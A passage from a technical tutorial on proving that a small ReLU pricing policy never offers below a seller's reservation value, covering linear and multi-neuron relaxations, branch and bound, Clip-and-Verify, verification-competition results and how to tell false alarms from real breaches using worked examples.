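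Older methods such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ give the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly can choose the lower slope separately, and Salman and colleagues report that they achieve better results than the methods with parallel lines. On policy A, however, parallel lines give bounds of 50 and 73.3 without any optimisation, as good as those from the optimised slopes.

### Where the triangle stops

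The backward pass uses a single lower line for each neuron, although the triangle has two lower sides. A linear program can use all three sides at once. It minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard solvers find the exact answer. For policy A, the program minimises 60 + 10 h1 − 20 h2 over the unknowns x1, x2, h1 and h2, subject to the constraints from the box and both triangles.

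The answer is still 50. The point x1 = 0, x2 = 0, h1 = 0, h2 = 0.5 satisfies every constraint and gives an offer of 60 − 10 = 50. No point can give less, because the triangle constraints imply that the offer is at least 50 + 10x1. The real network offers 60 at that input, since h2 is 0 there. The floor of 50 is a false alarm, because it is below the reservation value and the network's true lowest offer is not.

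Chiu and colleagues explain this loss by separating two sources of error, the choice of lines and the box of intervals over which the lines must be valid. They show that alpha-CROWN's choice of lines is the best possible for a given box. In policy A, the intervals allow any z1 between −1 and 2 with any z2 between −1 and 1, a rectangle with an area of 6. The pairs that the network can produce form a parallelogram with an area of 1. If the lines had to hold only on the parallelogram, the constant 60 would be a valid lower bound, so the whole shortfall of 10 comes from the rectangle.

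Salman and colleagues show that this limit applies to a class of methods. They fit interval propagation, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and several others into one framework, in which each method replaces every layer of activation functions with a convex relaxation of that layer alone. None of them can give better bounds than the method that uses the tightest such relaxation at every layer, which for ReLUs is the triangle relaxation.

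The limit also applies to methods that solve the dual of the optimisation problem. A solver for the original problem looks for the lowest offer that the relaxation allows, while a dual solver looks for the highest lower bound that it can prove. Salman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, these two values are equal. For policy A, the original solver finds the point with an offer of 50, and the dual solver finds the bound 50 + 10x1.

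### How much the limit costs in practice

This limit would be harmless if the best relaxation gave a bound close to the network's true minimum. Salman and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They computed the tightest triangle bound exactly, solving linear programs for the neurons inside the network as well as for the output. They compared it with a fast backward pass, an attack that searches for real failures, and an exact solver limited to one hour per problem.

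One test used a normally trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that reads handwritten digits. The researchers wanted to find the share of test images for which changing each pixel by up to 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, could lead to a wrong answer. The exact solver placed this share between 10.2% and 13.5%. The fast backward pass could only prove that it was at most 35.1%, and the tightest triangle bound lowered that to 26.4%. So for about 13% of the images, the network was safe but the tightest triangle bound failed to prove it.

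The gap was much smaller for networks trained to have good bounds. For one such network, with changes of up to 0.1, the exact share was 14.5%, the tightest triangle bound gave 17.2% and the fast pass gave 18.3%.

A second experiment measured the largest change that left the answer safe. It used only ten images per dataset because of the computation required. On the digit images, for networks trained normally or against attacks, the relaxations certified distances 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which the attack first succeeded. Some of this gap may come from the attack, which can miss failures at shorter distances.

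It is unclear how well these results carry over to a bargaining policy. The policy's box covers the full range of every input instead of a small neighbourhood of one image, which makes verification harder because larger regions make more neurons unstable. But if the policy has only two or three inputs, verification is easier in another way, because its box can be cut into many pieces, which is impractical for an image with hundreds of pixels. The barrier applies to each piece separately, and policy A needed only four pieces to overcome it.

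### Tighter relaxations of a single neuron

Salman and colleagues attribute the looseness to treating the neurons in a layer as if they varied independently, to errors in early layers that enlarge the intervals in later ones, and to the error that every unstable neuron adds. A method that improves on any of these can get past the barrier.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues do this while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle relates a neuron's output h to its sum z. They relate h directly to the inputs that make up the sum, and derive the smallest convex set for that larger relationship. For the second neuron of policy A, their formula gives two upper limits instead of one:

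h2 ≤ x1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2.

Both limits follow from the input ranges. Since x2 is never negative, x1 − x2 is at most x1, and since x1 is never more than 1, x1 − x2 is also at most 1 − x2. Neither x1 nor 1 − x2 is ever negative, so both limits also hold when the neuron is off and outputs 0. The triangle's upper line, (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, is the average of the two limits, so it is never below the smaller one.

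These limits are enough to prove the claim. Take two thirds of the first and one third of the second, which gives h2 ≤ (2/3)x1 + (1/3)(1 − x2), and use slope 2/3 for the lower line of h1. Then

offer ≥ 60 + (20/3)(2x1 − x2) − (40/3)x1 − (20/3)(1 − x2)

= 60 − 20/3, or about 53.3.

All the terms in x1 and x2 cancel. The lower bound of 53.3 is above 52, so the property is proved without splitting the box. With the corresponding limits for h1, the upper bound falls to 70, which is exact.

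A neuron with two inputs needs two limits, but one with 100 inputs could need up to about 5 × 10³⁰, which is too many to list. A program doesn't have to list them all. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a proposed solution and finds the most strongly violated limit in time proportional to the number of inputs. In policy A, the linear program with triangles has a solution with x1 = 0 and h2 = 0.5, which violates h2 ≤ x1. Adding that limit and solving again gives 53.3.

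Two verifiers, OptC2V and FastC2V, use this. OptC2V adds violated limits to the linear program in three rounds. FastC2V keeps the backward pass of DeepPoly and replaces a neuron's upper line with a violated limit. On policy A, FastC2V's lower bound would stay at 50, because it uses one upper line per neuron and the proof above needs a mixture of two.

Their tests also used networks that read digits. For each method, the table gives the average time per image and the number of the first 1,000 test images for which the method proved that no small change could alter a correct answer.

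| Method | 6 layers of 100: proved | Seconds | 9 layers of 200: proved | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 | 259 | 5.6 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 | 392 | 57.2 |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 | 50.5 | 307 | 2,824.7 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 136.7 | 528 | 3,450.7 |
| Images on which an attack failed | 842 | | 911 | |

On both networks, FastC2V proved more images than the full linear program with triangles and took much less time. The same was true on four of the other five networks. The exception was a larger network with convolutional layers, trained to be robust, on which the linear program proved 743 images and FastC2V 691. The last row is an upper bound on the number of images any method could prove, and even OptC2V was far below it. OptC2V took almost an hour per image on the larger network, which would be a burden for anyone with thousands of images, but less so for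 a seller with one box to check.

### Bounds on several neurons together

Even the tightest relaxation of a single neuron doesn't connect the outputs of two neurons in the same layer. A multi-neuron relaxation connects them by adding inequalities that involve several neurons at once.

Policy A has an inequality of this sort that gives the exact floor:

h1 ≥ 2 h2.

If the second neuron is off, h2 is 0 and the inequality h1 ≥ 2 h2 holds because h1 is never negative. If it is on, the offer is 60 + 10x2, as calculated earlier, so h1 − 2 h2 equals x2, which is also never negative. Since the offer equals 60 + 10(h1 − 2 h2), this single joint inequality implies that the offer is at least 60, which removes the entire gap.

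Finding joint inequalities over several neurons takes more work. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each group has many possible combinations of weights. kPoly, a verifier from 2019, uses joint inequalities within a layer. In the comparison by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, it verified 441 images on the network with six layers of 100 neurons and 506 on the one with nine layers of 200, close to OptC2V's results.

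Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint inequalities for only a few neurons and use ordinary lines for the rest. To choose the neurons, they adapt a rule that verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split into its on and off cases. They fix the weights of each inequality in advance and search for the tightest constant. For a pair of neurons, they solve this problem for each of the four on/off combinations and keep the weakest result, so that the inequality holds for all four.

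They restrict the weights to −1, 0 and 1 and the group to two or three neurons, because the number of inequalities grows from 4 for a pair to 20 for a triple and 72 for a group of four. The weight restriction would exclude the inequality h1 ≥ 2 h2, which has a weight of 2, from their candidates for policy A.

Shmuel and Katz illustrate the method on a small network whose output should never be negative. DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, which is too loose to prove this. Eight joint inequalities on one pair of neurons narrow the range to between 0.1 and 26.1, which does prove it. If the output were a seller's offer minus its reservation value, DeepPoly's negative lower bound would suggest a possible breach, which the joint inequalities rule out.

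In their main experiment, they used the method as the opening step of Marabou, a complete verifier. Marabou then solved 301 of 344 problems within a limit of just under four hours each, compared with 202 when it started with DeepPoly. A version that computed joint inequalities for nearly all unstable neurons solved only 94, because it ran out of time on most of the rest. However, none of the six networks used only ReLUs. Most used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. The results suggest that a few well-chosen joint inequalities are better than many, but they are indirect evidence for a policy like the ones considered here.

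Another way to connect neurons is semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming that can handle products of unknowns. The condition h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, and the last contains products. Semidefinite relaxations can therefore account for interactions between neurons in a layer. Salman and colleagues point out that these relaxations are not always tighter than the triangle. For example, the triangle can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

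The main drawback of semidefinite relaxations is speed. Chiu and colleagues describe them as prohibitively slow for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, whereas methods based on the backward pass can handle millions. A bargaining policy with a few hundred neurons is well below that limit. Chiu and colleagues also use semidefinite conditions to tighten the lines in a backward pass. On five image networks, this raised the share of images they could verify by between 17% and 57.5% compared with the best earlier methods. Those tests used ball-shaped regions around each image, so they are weaker evidence for a box of bids and times, although the method can be extended to boxes.

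## Finding the exact worst offer by branch and bound

The triangle relaxation proves only that policy A never offers below 50, although its lowest offer is 60. A verifier can close such a gap by dividing the problem into cases, bounding the offer in each, and dividing further wherever the bound is too low. This can bring the bound as close to the true lowest offer as the seller wants, but it can take a very long time.

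### Why the exact answer can be hard to find

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Dutta and colleagues note. The problem is hard because a network can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with yes/no unknowns and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Solving the puzzle means deciding whether some choice of answers makes every clause true, and every known method takes exponentially long on the worst puzzles.

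A bargaining policy can encode such a puzzle. Let each unknown be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means yes. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" fails, and 0 for the other seven combinations of yes and no. One neuron of this sort per clause, added together, counts the failed clauses. To discourage values between 0 and 1, the network adds a penalty x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. Now set

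offer = 50 + 10 × (failed clauses) + K × (sum of the penalties)

where K is so large that moving an input to its nearer end never raises the offer. The lowest offer is 50 if the puzzle has a solution and at least 60 if it has none. A verifier that proves a floor of 52 for this policy has therefore proved that the puzzle has no solution.

The field's annual contest tests verifiers on networks of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 random puzzles with 2 to 100 unknowns and up to five times as many clauses, each written as a network with one hidden layer. Four verifiers solved all 100, under time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per puzzle. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as networks grow, so it does not rule out a quick answer for a particular small policy.

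### Writing a neuron with a 0/1 variable

One way to get an exact answer is to hand the problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. As before, suppose that the sum z entering an unstable neuron lies between l and u. The encoding adds an unknown t, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u t

h ≤ z − l(1 − t)

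If t = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z and the neuron is on. If t = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h is zero and the neuron is off. Neurons that are always on or always off don't need a t. Policy A has two of these variables, with limits of −1 and 2 for the first neuron and −1 and 1 for the second. The minimum offer under these constraints is exactly 60.

The limits l and u affect how fast the solver runs. Solvers usually begin by letting every t take any value between 0 and 1, and the four constraints then allow exactly the triangle from the previous section. For policy A, this gives a starting floor of 50. Dutta and colleagues write the encoding with one large constant M in place of both limits, and suggest estimating M from the weights and the input box. If M were 100 for both neurons of policy A, the starting floor would be −940. The solver would still end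 at 60, but on a larger network such a low starting floor can slow it considerably.

A limit that is too small is worse, because it makes the answer unsound. If u were 0.5 for the second neuron, the constraints would rule out every input at which the bid exceeds the time left by more than 0.5, and the solver would miss any breach there. The limits therefore must come from a sound method such as interval propagation.

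### Local search and a global query

A solver could minimise the offer directly with this encoding, but Dutta and colleagues warn that this can be expensive. Their program, Sherlock, uses the mixed-integer solver only for yes/no questions and looks for extreme outputs by cheaper means. They describe the procedure for the highest output. For the lowest offer, with a tolerance δ, it works like this:

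1. Pick any input in the region.
2. Search locally. Find the piece of the input space in which the same neurons are on as at the current input. The offer is an affine function there, so a linear program finds the lowest offer on that piece. Move to that input and repeat until the offer stops falling.
3. Ask the mixed-integer solver whether any input in the whole region gives an offer at least δ below the lowest one found so far.
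4. If there is one, return to step 2 from that input. If there is none, the lowest offer found minus δ is a certified floor.

Each "yes" in step 3 lowers the offer by at least δ, so the loop must end. The floor is at most δ below the true minimum, because the policy actually makes the lowest offer found.

Suppose δ is 0.5 and Sherlock starts on policy A at a bid of 0.8 with 0.4 of the time left, where the offer is 64. Both neurons are on, so the offer on this linear piece is 60 + 10x2, and the linear program lowers x2 to 0 and finds a minimum offer of 60. The solver then looks for an input with an offer of 59.5 or less. No such input exists, so the certified floor is 59.5.

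Dutta and colleagues tested Sherlock on random networks with a tolerance of 0.001 and a limit of 20 minutes per network. It found the ranges of all 100 networks with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, in less than two seconds each. For networks with ten inputs and five layers of 50 neurons, it solved 99 out of 100 when 5% of the weights were non-zero, 8 when 20% were, and none when half were.

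Sherlock did better on networks trained to imitate a known function of two inputs, which are closer to a bargaining policy. It found the output ranges of six such networks, with 100 to 1,500 neurons, in less than ten minutes each on a laptop. It also found that the output of a controller with three inputs and 500 neurons stays between about −2.69 and 3.00.

Reluplex failed to find a range for four of the six networks within an hour. The comparison is not quite fair, because Reluplex returns only yes or no, so Dutta and colleagues had to run it repeatedly on smaller and smaller intervals to find each range, though they accepted a coarser tolerance of 0.01. Many of its runs on the random networks also ended early with an error.

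### The branch-and-bound loop

Mixed-integer solvers work by branch and bound. Specialised verifiers use the same procedure but usually replace the general linear programs with faster bounds, such as those from the backward pass. To prove a floor of 52, a verifier keeps a list of parts of the problem, which at first contains only the whole region, and repeats these steps:

1. Bound: take a part from the list and compute a sound lower bound on the offers in it.
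2. Prune: if the bound is at least 52, drop the part, because it cannot contain a breach.
3. Split: otherwise, divide the part into smaller ones and add them to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the claim is proved. If the verifier finds an actual input with an offer below 52, the claim is false. The lowest bound among all the parts, including the dropped ones, is a certified floor on offers in the whole region, even if time runs out before the search finishes.

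On policy A, one split on the sign of x1 − x2 is enough to find the exact minimum. Where x1 is at most x2, h2 is 0 and the offer is 60 + 10 h1. In the other half, the offer is 60 + 10x2, as the earlier algebra showed. The lower bound is therefore 60 in both halves, up from 50 without the split.

The verifier has to choose its lower lines again after each split. In the half where h2 is 0, the rule that CROWN and DeepPoly use would keep slope 1 for h1, giving the bound 60 + 20x1 − 10x2, which falls to 50 when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Slope 0 gives a bound of 60, and a search over slopes, as in alpha-CROWN, finds that slope.

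### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

A verifier can also split the input box, as the algorithm by Xiang and colleagues does. In the previous section, cutting the box for policy A into four raised the floor from linear bounds to 55. The box with low bids and little time left, where both inputs run from 0 to 0.5, is the one that holds the floor down. If that corner box has side s, its floor is 60 − 10s, because the second neuron is still unstable there and the top of its triangle is too high by up to s/2. Every other box has a floor of at least 60, so only the corner needs more cuts. Each round replaces the corner box with four smaller ones:

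| Floor to prove | Side of the corner box | Total boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 57 | 1/4 | 7 |
| 59.5 | 1/32 | 16 |
| 59.95 | 1/256 | 25 |

No number of cuts proves a floor of exactly 60 this way, whereas one split on a neuron does.

Input splitting has advantages for other networks. Halving the range of one input narrows the interval of every neuron that depends on it, at every depth, and the number of neurons doesn't limit how many cuts are useful. However, the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. The number of cases in neuron splitting doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but each unstable neuron can double it. Neuron splitting also ends after a finite number of steps, because once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the offer is an affine function on the remaining region and a linear program can find its exact minimum.

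PyRAT, a French verifier, can split inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both inputs and neurons at once. A bargaining policy with two or three inputs is a good candidate for input splitting, unless its lowest offer is very close to the reservation value. A policy with dozens of inputs is better suited to neuron splitting.

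### Using the condition that a split adds

A neuron split adds a condition on the inputs that usually doesn't line up with the sides of the box. Suppose a verifier splits the first neuron of policy A instead of the second. In the half where this neuron is off, 2x1 is at most x2 and h1 is 0, so the triangle for h2 gives

offer ≥ 50 − 10x1 + 10x2.

The backward pass then takes the lowest value over the whole box, which is 40, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. But this input is outside the half, because 2x1 is larger than x2 there. A linear program could include the condition directly but would be slower.

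Beta-CROWN brings the condition into the backward pass with a multiplier β. It is one of the components of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors. In this half x2 − 2x1 is never negative, so subtracting β(x2 − 2x1) from the lower bound, for any β that is not negative, cannot push the bound above the true offer. The result is

offer ≥ 50 + (2β − 10)x1 + (10 − β)x2.

With β = 0 the floor is 40, as before. With any β from 5 to 10, neither coefficient is negative and the floor is 50. The verifier can search for a good β the same way it searches for good slopes.

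The other half, where the first neuron is on, also has a floor of 50. Splitting the first neuron therefore doubled the number of parts without raising the floor, while splitting the second gave a floor of 60 straight away. On a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, a few poor choices in a row can multiply the work many times, so verifiers use rules of thumb to rank the neurons.

A useful way to choose which neuron to split is to compare the constants that the neurons' lines add to the bound in the backward pass. For policy A, the upper line for h2 is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, which has a constant of 1/2. Multiplying by the weight of −20 gives −10, the whole gap between 50 and 60. The lower line for h1 has no constant, so the rule picks h2. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this kind, from an earlier method called BaBSR, to choose which neurons get a more careful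 bound.

### Clip-and-Verify

Most verifiers that split neurons compute each hidden neuron's interval once, before splitting, and use it in every part. Zhou and colleagues explain that updating the intervals after each split would take too much computation, because hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. The old intervals remain sound but become wider than necessary. For example, in the half of policy A where 2x1 is at most x2, x1 − x2 can't be positive, but the verifier still uses the interval from −1 to 1.

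Their method, complete clipping, uses the split condition to tighten the intervals. To find the highest value of x1 − x2 in this half, it subtracts a multiple of 2x1 − x2, which is never positive there:

x1 − x2 ≤ (1 − 2β)x1 + (β − 1)x2.

The best multiplier is always either zero or a value at which a coefficient becomes zero, here 0.5 or 1. The program sorts these values and finds the best one without a general solver. At β = 0.5 the right-hand side is −0.5x2, which is never above 0, so the second neuron is off throughout the half where the first neuron is off, and the floor there is 60. In the half where the first neuron is on, the same calculation narrows the interval for x1 − x2 from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 1]. This raises the floor there from 50 to 53.3, which is enough to prove the claim even though the verifier split the less useful neuron.

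Relaxed clipping takes less computation. It shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all the inputs satisfying the condition, and recomputes every interval over the new box. Where 2x1 is at most x2, x1 is at most 0.5, so the box loses half its width and the floor rises to 53.3. Where 2x1 is at least x2, each input can still take any value in its range, so the box doesn't shrink and the floor stays at 50. In one network that Zhou and colleagues describe, with three hidden layers and more than 6,000 neurons, recomputing the intervals took 0.3 seconds per part, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass.

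Clipping can also help when the verifier splits inputs, because a failed bound often proves the claim for some of the inputs. Without any splits, the backward pass for policy A gives offer ≥ 50 + 10x1. This bound is too low to prove the claim for the whole box, but it proves a floor of 52 wherever x1 is at least 0.2. The verifier can discard those inputs and bound the offer again on the remaining strip, where x1 runs from 0 to 0.2. The new floor is 56, which proves the seller's claim without splitting the box.

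Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN. On the aircraft advice networks from MathWorks' example, complete clipping cut the number of parts the verifier had to examine from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. With relaxed clipping, the verifier examined 3.1 million parts but finished faster, in 151 seconds. On a set of networks that predict quantities inside computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of parts but almost doubled the time, from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because it added work on each part.

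The gains were larger on some difficult control problems. One of them concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor, and α,β-CROWN without clipping failed to solve it in three days. Relaxed clipping solved it in about 58 hours and complete clipping in about 22. On a version with a larger region, complete clipping needed 29 hours and about 1.5 billion parts, and the other two methods did not finish.

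### Cutting planes

A verifier can also make each part easier with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove points from the relaxation without removing any real behaviour that matters. One example is the joint inequality h1 ≥ 2 h2, which gave the exact floor for policy A in the previous section. According to Zhou and colleagues, GCP-CROWN builds general cutting planes into the backward pass, and the later BICCOS derives them from conflicts found during the search.

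Suppose a verifier has shown that no breach is possible when neurons 3 and 7 are both on. If t3 and t7 are their 0/1 variables, any breach must satisfy t3 + t7 ≤ 1. Adding that inequality to the other parts of the search saves the verifier from checking the same combination again under different settings of the other neurons. Programs that solve logic puzzles rule out failed combinations in a similar way.

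Methods that use cutting planes take longer per problem but prove more. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, on a small image classifier, beta-CROWN proved that small changes could not alter the answer for 42% of the images, taking an average of 4 seconds per image. GCP-CROWN, with cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver, raised this to 47.5% and took 10.5 seconds. BICCOS reached 48% in 9 seconds, and adding clipping to it cut the time to 7.5 seconds without changing the percentage. Attacks had already succeeded on enough images that no method could have exceeded 53%.

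### Stopping at 52 or looking for the highest floor

A seller who only needs to know that the policy never offers below 52 should have the verifier check only that. The verifier can then drop a part as soon as its bound reaches 52, which takes four boxes for policy A, compared with 16 for a floor of 59.5. Policy A is a mild case because only one corner is difficult. When the difficult inputs lie along a line, halving the box side doubles the number of boxes needed there, and when they fill an area, it quadruples the number.

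A higher certified floor is useful if the reservation value might change. If the seller has proved only that the policy never offers below 52, and a dealer then raises its bid for the item from 52 to 58, the reservation value rises to 58 and the old proof no longer covers it. A certified floor of 59.5 would still be enough, and it would also meet the threshold of 55 that applies when the software rounds prices down to a multiple of 5.

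Sherlock searches for the highest floor directly. A seller with an ordinary yes/no verifier can find it by bisection. If the seller has proved a floor of 52 for policy A and a few tests have found an offer of 60, the highest provable floor is between 52 and 60. If the verifier then proves 56, 58, 59 and 59.5 in turn, the floor is within 0.5 of the true minimum. Each proof is harder than the last, so it makes sense to prove the reservation value first, save that proof, and use any remaining time on higher floors.

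When the lowest offer exactly equals the reservation value, there is no margin for a loose bound, so input splitting may run forever, as it would for policy A with a reservation value of 60. The verifier then has to treat the neurons exactly to prove that the policy never offers below its reservation value.

### What verifiers can solve now

The annual contest is the best public measure of what is practical. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered in 2025 and that α,β-CROWN, which added Clip-and-Verify that year, came first. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, or about 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code.

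Several of the sets of problems resemble a bargaining policy in having few inputs:

| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved by the best verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | about 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 | 15 minutes | 60 of 60 |
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
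| Quadrotor stability | 6 | 275 | under 30 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

The lattice problems are the closest match to the seller's question. Each network has one output and two inputs that vary over a full square, and the verifier must determine whether the output can cross a given number. However, the networks have a special structure with many zero weights, so they may be easier to verify than an ordinary trained policy with the same number of parameters.

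The aircraft turn advice networks each have 300 neurons in six layers. Ladner and colleagues recall that verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. Three verifiers now solve all 186 problems within the two-minute limit, and PyRAT took under three seconds for each of the first 45. These problems also show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN and alpha-CROWN bounds but never splits, proved 54 of the 139 true claims, while the best verifiers proved them all.

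The largest failures were on images. Ladner and colleagues also describe 60 difficult verification problems on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The best verifier solved 38 of them, with an average time limit of six minutes per problem.

A small network can still be hard to verify. The quadrotor problems have only six inputs and 275 parameters, but just two verifiers solved all 80, and the next best solved 9. The input regions in these problems are rings, bounded by values of another function, instead of plain boxes. For a policy with a few inputs, a few hundred neurons and a plain box, the results suggest that a seller can expect an answer within minutes on a single rented machine, although none of the problem sets includes a bargaining policy. Eight of the 13 verifiers also gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample.

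## Telling a false alarm from a real breach

If a verifier runs out of time, the seller may have only a floor below 52 and no counterexample. The seller then has to work out whether the floor is loose or the policy really offers less than 52 for some input. Policy A's linear floor of 50 was a false alarm, but changing one of the policy's weights produces a similar alarm that is real.

### Policy B

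Policy B is policy A with the weight −20 changed to −30:

offer = 60 + 10 h1 − 30 h2

If the bid x1 is at most the time left x2, the second neuron is off and the offer is at least 60, as before. If x1 is at least x2, both neurons are on and the offer is

60 + 10(2x1 − x2) − 30(x1 − x2) = 60 − 10x1 + 20x2.

The bid no longer cancels out, and a higher bid now lowers the price. The lowest offer is 50, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so a buyer who makes the highest possible bid at the deadline gets a price 2 below the seller's reservation value of 52. The offer is below 52 wherever x1 is more than 0.8 + 2x2, which is a thin triangle in one corner that covers 1% of the box.

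With the same lines as for policy A, the backward pass gives

offer ≥ 60 + 10(2x1 − x2) − 15(x1 − x2 + 1) = 45 + 5x1 + 5x2,

so the linear floor is 45. Both policies therefore have a floor below 52, but policy A never offers less than 60 and policy B goes down to 50. How far the floor falls short is a poor guide to which alarm is real. Interval propagation gives the safe policy A a floor of 40, which is lower than policy B's linear floor.

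### The procedure

A seller with a floor below 52 can take four steps:

1. Run the policy at the input where the relaxation reaches its floor.
2. Search for low offers by gradient descent from many starting inputs.
3. Put the two results together. The true lowest offer lies between the sound floor and the lowest offer found.
4. If 52 is still inside that bracket, tighten it from either end until one end crosses 52.

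Some verifiers already work in a similar order. According to its developers' description in the contest report by Kaulen and colleagues, NNV first tries a fixed number of sample inputs. If none is a counterexample, it computes a loose relaxation, then a tighter one, and finally uses an exact method until it succeeds or runs out of time.

The first step takes only one run of the network. The bound for policy B, 45 + 5x1 + 5x2, is lowest at x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. The relaxation reaches 45 there by setting h2 to 0.5, but the network's actual h2 is 0 and the policy offers 60. This input is harmless, as it was for policy A, but policy B has a breach at the other end of the bid range.

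### Gradient descent on the inputs

Gradient descent usually adjusts a network's weights during training, but here it adjusts the inputs while the weights stay fixed. At each step, the program computes how fast the offer changes with each input, moves the inputs a little in the direction that lowers the offer, and moves any input that has left the box back to its edge.

Suppose the search on policy B starts at a bid of x1 = 0.6 with x2 = 0.2 of the time left, where the offer is 58. The offer changes by −10 per unit of x1 and +20 per unit of x2. With a step size of 0.02, the first step raises the bid by 0.2 to 0.8. The time left would fall by 0.4, but the program stops it at 0. The offer there is exactly 52, which is still allowed. The next step reaches x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the offer is 60 + 20 − 30 = 50. This is below the reservation value, so the input is a counterexample,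 and anyone can check it by hand.

A search that starts from the relaxation's lowest point, x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, never moves, although raising the bid to 0.1 would lower the offer to 59. The sums entering both neurons are exactly zero at that point, and most software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, so the computed gradient is zero.

Other starting points get stuck because the offer is flat over part of the box. Where x1 is less than half of x2, both neurons are off and the offer is always 60. If x1 starts between half of x2 and x2, descent moves into that flat area and stops. These two areas make up half of the box, and every start in the other half leads to the breach. One random start therefore misses the breach half the time, while 20 random starts all miss it only about once in a million attempts.

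A seller can't do this calculation for a larger network, because nobody knows what share of the starts leads to a breach, and it can be tiny. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at inputs chosen in advance and right answers nearly everywhere else. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that a gradient search with 1,000 starts and 5,000 steps had failed to find. In two of the networks, they measured the distance from the planted counterexamples to the nearest input with a right answer. It averaged less than 0.001, while the search regions extended 0.5 or 0.2 in each direction.

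Four verifiers then tried the problems, with 100 seconds for each. They missed most of the planted counterexamples. On the two fully connected designs, the closest to a bargaining policy, the best verifiers found about 11% of them on one and 25% on the other. Some verifiers also reported false claims as proved. One cause was a bug in how a shared software library handled average-pooling layers, which its developers have since fixed. No verifier reported a false claim as proved on the fully connected networks.

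A breach this hard to find is unlikely in an ordinary trained policy. But a seller who buys a policy from an outside developer should not take a failed search as proof that the policy is safe.

### Tightening the bracket

After the search, the bracket for policy A is 50 to 60, which contains the reservation value of 52. The bracket for policy B is 45 to 50, entirely below 52, so its breach is real. If every descent had started from x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, the bracket for policy B would have been 45 to 60, and the seller would still not know which alarm was real.

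Extra starting points can only lower the top of the bracket, and splitting can only raise the bottom. Cutting the box into four, as before, gives these linear floors:

| Bid x1 | Time left x2 | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 55 | 52.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 60 | 57.5 |

The lower bound on policy A's offer is now above 52 in every box, which proves the claim for A. Policy B has one box left. Both neurons are always on in that box, so its lower bound of 50 is exact, and B offers 50 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Repeating the first step on this box, running the policy at the relaxation's lowest point, finds this counterexample without any descent, so the step is worth repeating after each split.

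A counterexample close to the limit needs more care. Kaulen and colleagues report that rounding sometimes made the same counterexample produce different outputs on different hardware, so a breach on one machine was not a breach on another. They had not seen this in earlier contests. They scored the 2025 contest twice, the second time with a tolerance of one millionth when checking each breach.

A seller can avoid the problem by running the counterexample in the software that will make the offers, on the same type of machine. If that software rounds prices to whole cents, an offer of 51.999999 becomes 52.00, but policy B's offer of 50 is still a breach.

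### Why sampled ranges err on the wrong side

Some programs estimate a network's output range by running it on many inputs and recording the lowest and highest results. The policy makes each of these offers, so the lowest one can be above the true minimum but never below it. A certified floor has to be at or below the true minimum.

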